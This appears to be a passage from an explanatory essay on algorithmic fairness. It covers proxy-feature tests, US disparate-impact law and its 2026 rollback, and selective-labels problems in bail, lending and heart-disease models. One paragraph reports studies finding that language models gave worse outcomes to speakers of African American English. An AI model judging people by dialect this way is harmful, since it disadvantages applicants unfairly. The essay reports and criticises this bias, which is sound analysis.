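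Companies often check one feature at a time instead. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites interviews in which lenders described keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables. Each of the hundred clues has a correlation of only 0.2 with group membership, so a reviewer might well put all of them on the green list. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that accurate decisions often require factors that correlate with protected attributes, and that there is no obvious way to say how much correlation should cause concern.

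Sharma's paper, from November 2026, offers a different test. It divides a feature's values into ranges, finds the share of people in each range who belong to the group, and flags the feature if any share reaches a threshold:

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's share of the people in the data, and *B* is the factor by which a range must multiply the odds of membership. With *B* = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and about 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a range to multiply the smaller group's odds by about 614, compared with 19 for the larger group.

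Sharma tried the test on artificial features, with a group that made up 20% of the records and a threshold of 82.6%. These are the average results for features built with a strength of 40:

| How the feature reveals the group | Highest share in any range | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises steadily with the value | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Share jumps in one middle range | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
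| One rare value reveals it | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

AUC and correlation almost entirely miss the pocket in the middle, while the new measure is about as high for the pocket as for the steady rise. The new measure is less reliable near the threshold. Features built with a strength of exactly 19 averaged between 0.74 and 0.81, so the test would often have passed them.

On the Adult census dataset, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female, which is reassuring but unsurprising. It also flagged work in private households, where 94% of the 242 people were women. The results for country of birth are more useful. *Mutual information*, a common measure of overall association, ranked birth in the United States as more informative about Asian or Pacific Islander race than birth in China, India or Vietnam. American birth is mostly evidence against membership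 of that group, but it scores highly because so many people share it. The new test instead flagged the countries of birth where the group is concentrated.

This test would also miss the hundred weak clues. Each multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so each would pass, although together they reveal the group. Sharma acknowledges this limitation. Lenders also seldom know applicants' race, so they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates dilute the shares. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate, but that correction fails for a feature such as postcode, which the estimate already uses.

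Sharma also proposes that lenders alter a flagged feature instead of deleting it. In Californian census data, low educational attainment was a sign that a person had listed their race as "some other race". Removing education lowered the AUC of a model predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887, while most of the altered versions kept between 51% and 89% of education's benefit. But the test flagged education only because Sharma had lowered *B* to 3. The alteration also relies on what the other features reveal about the group, so the features together still encode it. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. Anyone can check the formula, but the company chooses *B*, and Sharma suggests using features the company already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points.

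A narrower definition, which Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, counts a feature as a proxy only if its link to the group is the sole reason it predicts the outcome. The weak clues in the biased-ratings example are proxies in this sense, and a credit score generally is not. Sharma objects that the same feature could then be a proxy for one task and not for another, but that seems reasonable for a definition concerned with how features are used. The definition's main problem is that almost any real feature has a little predictive value beyond its link to the group, so very few would count as proxies.

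Checking features one by one is even harder with language models, because a single letter or résumé can contain a name, a school and a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024, cited in Sharma) found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026, also cited in Sharma) found that this kind of bias grew when models compared texts in different dialects side by side. A model makes this kind of comparison when an employer asks it to rank applicants against each other, and deleting the names does not remove the dialect. Rewriting every text in standard English might remove it, but researchers have done little to check whether the rewriting preserves the meaning.

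### Why an accurate proxy may be lawful

American employment law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which usually means intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. Barocas and Selbst's legal argument concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and goes as follows:

1. Where nobody can show intent, disparate impact is the most promising claim for people whom a model has harmed.
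2. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. Under case law and the federal guidelines, a practice can meet that standard if it predicts future job outcomes.
3. Data mining is designed to find correlations that predict such outcomes.
4. So unless someone can show that the correlations are spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even when the correlations reflect past prejudice or flawed data.

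The third step is weaker than it looks, because an employer who shows that the model in the biased-ratings example predicts the ratings has not shown that it predicts good work. A court that asked how the raters reached their judgments could reject the defence. But the person suing would need access to the data and the model to raise the question, and companies tend to treat both as trade secrets.

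Kim criticises the second step. She argues that if "job-related" only means "correlated with something about the job", every competently built model passes and the defence is a tautology. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, but nobody knows why. Kim would require employers to prove that errors in the data or the model's construction are not biasing the results. Under this rule, an employer who could not explain what drives a model's predictions could not defend the model by pointing to a correlation.

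Kim argues that the statute supports this. Section 703(a)(2) forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. When Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into the law in 1991, it put the test in a separate subsection and left those words unchanged. Kim infers that they can still have a separate meaning, which covers what she calls *classification bias*. But she would let an employer defend a biased model by showing that the whole selection process is unbiased, a defence that the Supreme Court rejected in 1982.

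Her reading is possible, but courts have generally treated section 703(a)(2) as the source of disparate-impact law, not an addition to it. Her best Supreme Court support is a passing remark about segregated dormitories, which she admits is ambiguous. She disagrees with Barocas and Selbst more about what the law's text allows than about how judges have applied it.

The two kinds of claim also conflict. Cofone says in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that a company must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment and consider them to avoid disparate impact. He proposes altering the data before training the model. Sharma's adjusted features are one version of that idea, and Sharma says its legality is unsettled.

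### The law in late 2026

In 2026 the federal government moved away from disparate-impact enforcement. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office said an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any model that predicts something useful would pass this test, which brings the government's official position close to Kim's tautology.

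Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* reports that the commission has also voted to propose that employers stop reporting the demographics of their workforces, which would make disparities harder for outsiders to find. These steps do not repeal the 1991 statute, the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and workers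 can still bring their own cases.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates developers without requiring anyone to prove harm first. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit, must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. Under strict safeguards, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, much as Kim recommends. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

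## Selective labels and deployment: decisions made before and after the model

In the cases so far, every training record had a label, even if some labels were wrong. But in bail, lending and medicine, an earlier decision often determines whether a label exists. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. A bank observes repayment only from people it lent to, and a hospital confirms a blocked artery only in patients a doctor sent for testing. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), although medical statisticians had long known a version of it as verification bias.

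### Why released defendants are a poor guide to the rest

Let *X* be the features in a defendant's file, *D* the judge's decision (1 for release) and *Y* the outcome (1 for a missed hearing). The records contain *X* for everyone but *Y* only where *D* = 1. A model can therefore learn P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), while the court wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the risk for any defendant with those features. The two can differ because the judge also considered things that weren't in the file.

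Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Half come to court with relatives who promise to get them to their hearing, and 10% of this group would miss it if released. The other half come alone, and 50% of them would miss it, so the true risk for this file is 30%. The judge releases 80 defendants from the first group and 20 from the second. Of these 100 people, 18 miss their hearing, so the model learns to estimate the risk at 18%. Of the 100 people jailed, 42 would have missed it. A test on released defendants would not reveal the error, because 18% is the correct rate for them.

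Selective labels can also create a disparity between identical groups. Suppose a second group of 200 has the same files and the same mix of people, but the judge does not consider their relatives and releases 50 from each half. Of the 100 released, 30 miss a hearing. A model with a proxy for group membership will estimate the risk at 18% for the first group and 30% for the second, although the true risk is 30% for both.

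Every label in this example is correct, so relabelling the same people would change nothing. Ten times as many cases from the same judge would still give 18%, so the problem is not a shortage of records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* adds that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the judge used only the file. One reason is that if judges always detain people with a certain kind of file, there are no released cases of that kind to give extra weight.

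### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a way to compare a model with judges without guessing any missing outcomes. The method, called *contraction*, relies on some judges releasing more people than others:

1. Take the most lenient judge, who releases 90 of 100 defendants. Of these, 18 fail, meaning that they miss a hearing or commit an offence.
2. Take a stricter judge, who releases 80 of 100 comparable defendants, of whom 14 fail.
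3. Have the model rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and remove the riskiest 10. That leaves 80, the same number as the stricter judge released.
4. Count the failures that remain. If 8 of the 10 had failed, 10 failures are left, against the stricter judge's 14.

Removing 10 people at random would have cut the failures by 2 on average. The stricter judge's extra detentions cut them by 4, and the model's cut them by 8. With 100 cases per judge, the gap between 10 and 14 failures could easily be luck, so a real comparison needs many more cases.

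*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, a source of chance variation in who gets released. A more lenient judge could have released a defendant who was detained. This approach requires courts to assign cases as if at random, since otherwise lenient judges may get lower-risk defendants. It also requires that judges affect failures only through the decision to release. If a stricter judge also orders more supervision, fewer released defendants may fail for that reason.

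Contraction cannot test the model's decisions about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained. It leaves them in jail, so it tests the model as an addition to the judge's decisions, not a replacement for them. It also gives no estimate for release rates above 90%.

### What the bail studies found

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates what a model could achieve in bail decisions, partly by using the near-random assignment of judges. In one simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, which matters because judges may care more about violence than about other offences. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The simulation assumes, however, that courts act on the model's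 ranking.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, tried to account for the people whom contraction leaves out. They used New York City arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013, in which judges released 72% of defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would match the rate for all defendants. No judge does this, but some release 85% or more, so they extended the trend across judges to full release. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% see misconduct rates of 28%, 30% and 32%, a straight line gives 34% at full release. This extrapolation is the weak point, since the people whom no judge releases may be riskier than the trend suggests.

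They then compared the risk scores of Black and white defendants with the same misconduct outcome, known or estimated. For a model that adds up weighted features, the average gap is

Δ = Σ Γ*ₖ*β*ₖ*

where Γ*ₖ* is how much higher feature *k* is for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome, and β*ₖ* is the weight the model gives that feature. If a prior felony conviction is 5 percentage points more common and adds 0.10 to the score, it contributes half a point to the gap. In total, a conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher, or 8%. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, their earlier work on the same city, a more sophisticated model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 points higher than for Black defendants with identical misconduct potential. Neither model used race.

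Correcting only for the missing outcomes cut the mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Subtracting Γ*ₖ* from each of a Black defendant's features removed the gap, and the error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The feature adjustment worked almost as well with data from released defendants only and no correction for selection. So in New York the selective labels mainly reduced accuracy, while the features produced the disparity.

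The correction supplies missing outcomes, but misconduct here means a missed hearing or a rearrest, so any bias in whom the police arrest remains. A gap between people with the same outcome also doesn't prove that the features are faulty, because it can come from a difference in the groups' overall rates, as with COMPAS's false positives. Arnold and colleagues concede that the adjustment's legal standing is unclear, since it uses race explicitly.

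### Heart models that ranked untested patients backwards

In medicine, a model trained on selective labels can rank untested patients worse than chance. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from an emergency department. The models learned from patients who had a catheter test of their heart arteries, and predicted who would get a stent or bypass within ten days. The models' AUCs for this outcome were 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, the AUCs for a major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, and an AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tend to have fewer events.

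The cause is disease that an ECG cannot show. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones, and 100 in each group have this hidden disease. Of the other 900 in each group, 10% of those with normal ECGs and 30% of those with abnormal ones have visible disease. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs, whether or not they have hidden disease. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 80 of the 100 with hidden disease, because of their symptoms, but only 90 of the other 900.

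| ECG | Tested patients | Share ill | Untested patients | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 170 | 52% | 830 | 12% |
| Abnormal | 900 | 37% | 100 | 37% |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG goes with more disease among them, but that rule is backwards for the untested patients. The same process can produce a disparity between women and men. If doctors took women's symptoms less seriously and tested only 40 of 100 women with hidden disease, 38% of tested women with normal ECGs would be ill, compared with 52% of tested men with normal ECGs. A model that could tell the sexes apart would give these women lower scores than the men, although just as many of them are ill.

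A common correction gives more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resemble those of untested patients. In the table, this would make the 170 patients with normal ECGs count for more, but 52% of them would still be ill. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, this weighting left the AUC at 0.378. Weighting by the true testing probabilities, which also depended on symptoms missing from the model's inputs, raised it to 0.638, as did training only on disease that an ECG can show. Hospitals rarely know the true probabilities, so training only on that disease is more practical if their records distinguish the types of disease.

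The fall from 0.740 to 0.381 overstates the effect of selection alone, because the tested and untested patients had different outcomes. A second experiment avoids that problem by scoring several models on the same outcome in the same untested patients. A model trained on suddenly blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, reached 0.709, while one trained on a broad mixture of heart conditions reached 0.517. A model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310, but that result is harder to interpret because heart attack patients were labeled as not having unstable angina in the model's training data. The model may therefore have learned to score heart attacks low even without selective testing.

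### What can be concluded without random assignment

Banks don't usually assign applicants to loan officers at random, and hospitals don't usually assign patients to doctors that way. Without random assignment, researchers can still calculate the range of failure rates that the missing outcomes allow. If a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 160 fail, the failure rate if all 1,000 were released would be between 16% and 36%, depending on how many of the 200 jailed defendants would have failed.

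That range is too wide to be much use, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that two decision rules can sometimes still be compared. Where the rules agree about a person, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose they disagree about 100 people in one group, and the outcomes are known for 70 of them. The new rule is right about 55 of the 70 and the old rule about 15. Even if the old rule is right about all 30 unknown cases, the new rule makes 10 fewer errors. If the new rule had the same lead of 40 but there were 50 unknown cases, either rule could have fewer errors.

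Their test checks whether some rule can do better than the current one for both groups in this way, without widening the gap between how often each group gets the decision. That gap can be measured without labels. If no rule passes, the current one may still be poor, but the data cannot show it. The test also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. It requires both outcomes to appear among the labelled cases for every kind of file, so it cannot help with people whom nobody ever releases. The method has no published application yet.

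### When a model's decisions choose its next data

When an organisation uses a model to make decisions, those decisions determine which labels are available to train the next version. Suppose 80% of applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank lends to a group only if its estimated repayment rate is at least 70%. The bank has made 1,000 loans to group A, so its estimate for A is close to 80%. It has made only 10 loans to group B, and 4 of those borrowers happened to default, so its estimate for B is 60%. Four or more defaults in 10 loans would occur by chance about one time in eight. The bank stops lending to B, gets no new repayment records, and keeps the 60% estimate indefinitely. If the first 10 borrowers had all repaid, the bank would have kept lending and soon corrected its overestimate.

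The bank cannot detect this by checking its customers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among accepted applicants do not guarantee equal results overall. For example, one common measure is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. Among people who got a loan, that share is 100% in every group, even if it differs between groups among all applicants.

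Filling in the missing outcomes with a second model can mislead too. Suppose that model underestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 20 percentage points in both groups. If the bank rejects half of one group and a tenth of the other, the error lowers the first group's estimated repayment rate by 10 points and the second's by 2, which creates a false gap of 8 points.

A bank can break the loop by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants below its cut-off, which produces the labels it lacks. Somebody has to bear the cost of the defaults. The equivalent in bail or medicine is to release some defendants or test some patients by lottery. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm also encourages exploration. In partly simulated environments, it came close to the fairness of a system with access to every outcome, but real applicants may react to refusals in ways that a simulation leaves out.

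### Human review

A model that passes its tests can still have little effect, or an unintended one, once people use it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes examples from several fields. In outside tests, a widely used model for detecting sepsis missed 67% of patients who had it, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff can learn to ignore alerts that are this frequent. In a large employment-services pilot, officials gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely disregarded it. By contrast, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. That trial tested advice and data together, so it doesn't show that predictions alone would have helped.

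In Kentucky, the effect of a risk assessment tool faded while the tool stayed in use. After the state made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of the rise had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. Testing the scores' accuracy would not have revealed this decline. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded from Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

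Overrides can also create a disparity that is absent from the model's recommendations. Suppose a model recommends release for 70% of each of two groups, and judges overrule 5% of those recommendations in one group and 15% in the other. The release rates become 66.5% and 59.5%, although an audit of the model alone would show equal rates.

Defenders of human review can reply that judges and doctors know things the model doesn't. In the heart example, a doctor who ignored a low score because of a patient's symptoms would often be right. But a reviewer who shares the prejudice in the labels has no such advantage. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring case, if the original raters were asked to check the model's choices, they would probably approve the ones that matched their own ratings.

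A randomised trial can measure whether seeing a score helps judges, even though no one can observe how detained people would have behaved if released. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without a score and release 800 people, of whom 150 fail and 650 do not. In another 1,000 cases, assigned at random, judges see the score and release 850 people, of whom 165 fail and 685 do not. Judges with the score wrongly detained about 35 fewer people, because the number who would not fail if released is about the same in both groups and cancels out of the comparison. They also wrongly released 15 more people, so they made about 20 fewer errors overall.

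*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that such trials can compare judges with and without AI in this way. They can only put bounds on how well AI would perform alone, because the AI never makes the decisions itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of a pretrial risk score and found that its recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate.

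Outside an experiment, reviewers get feedback on only some of their overrides. A judge who releases a defendant against the score's recommendation will find out if that was a mistake, but a judge who overrides the score to detain someone will not, because the defendant never gets the chance to return to court after release.
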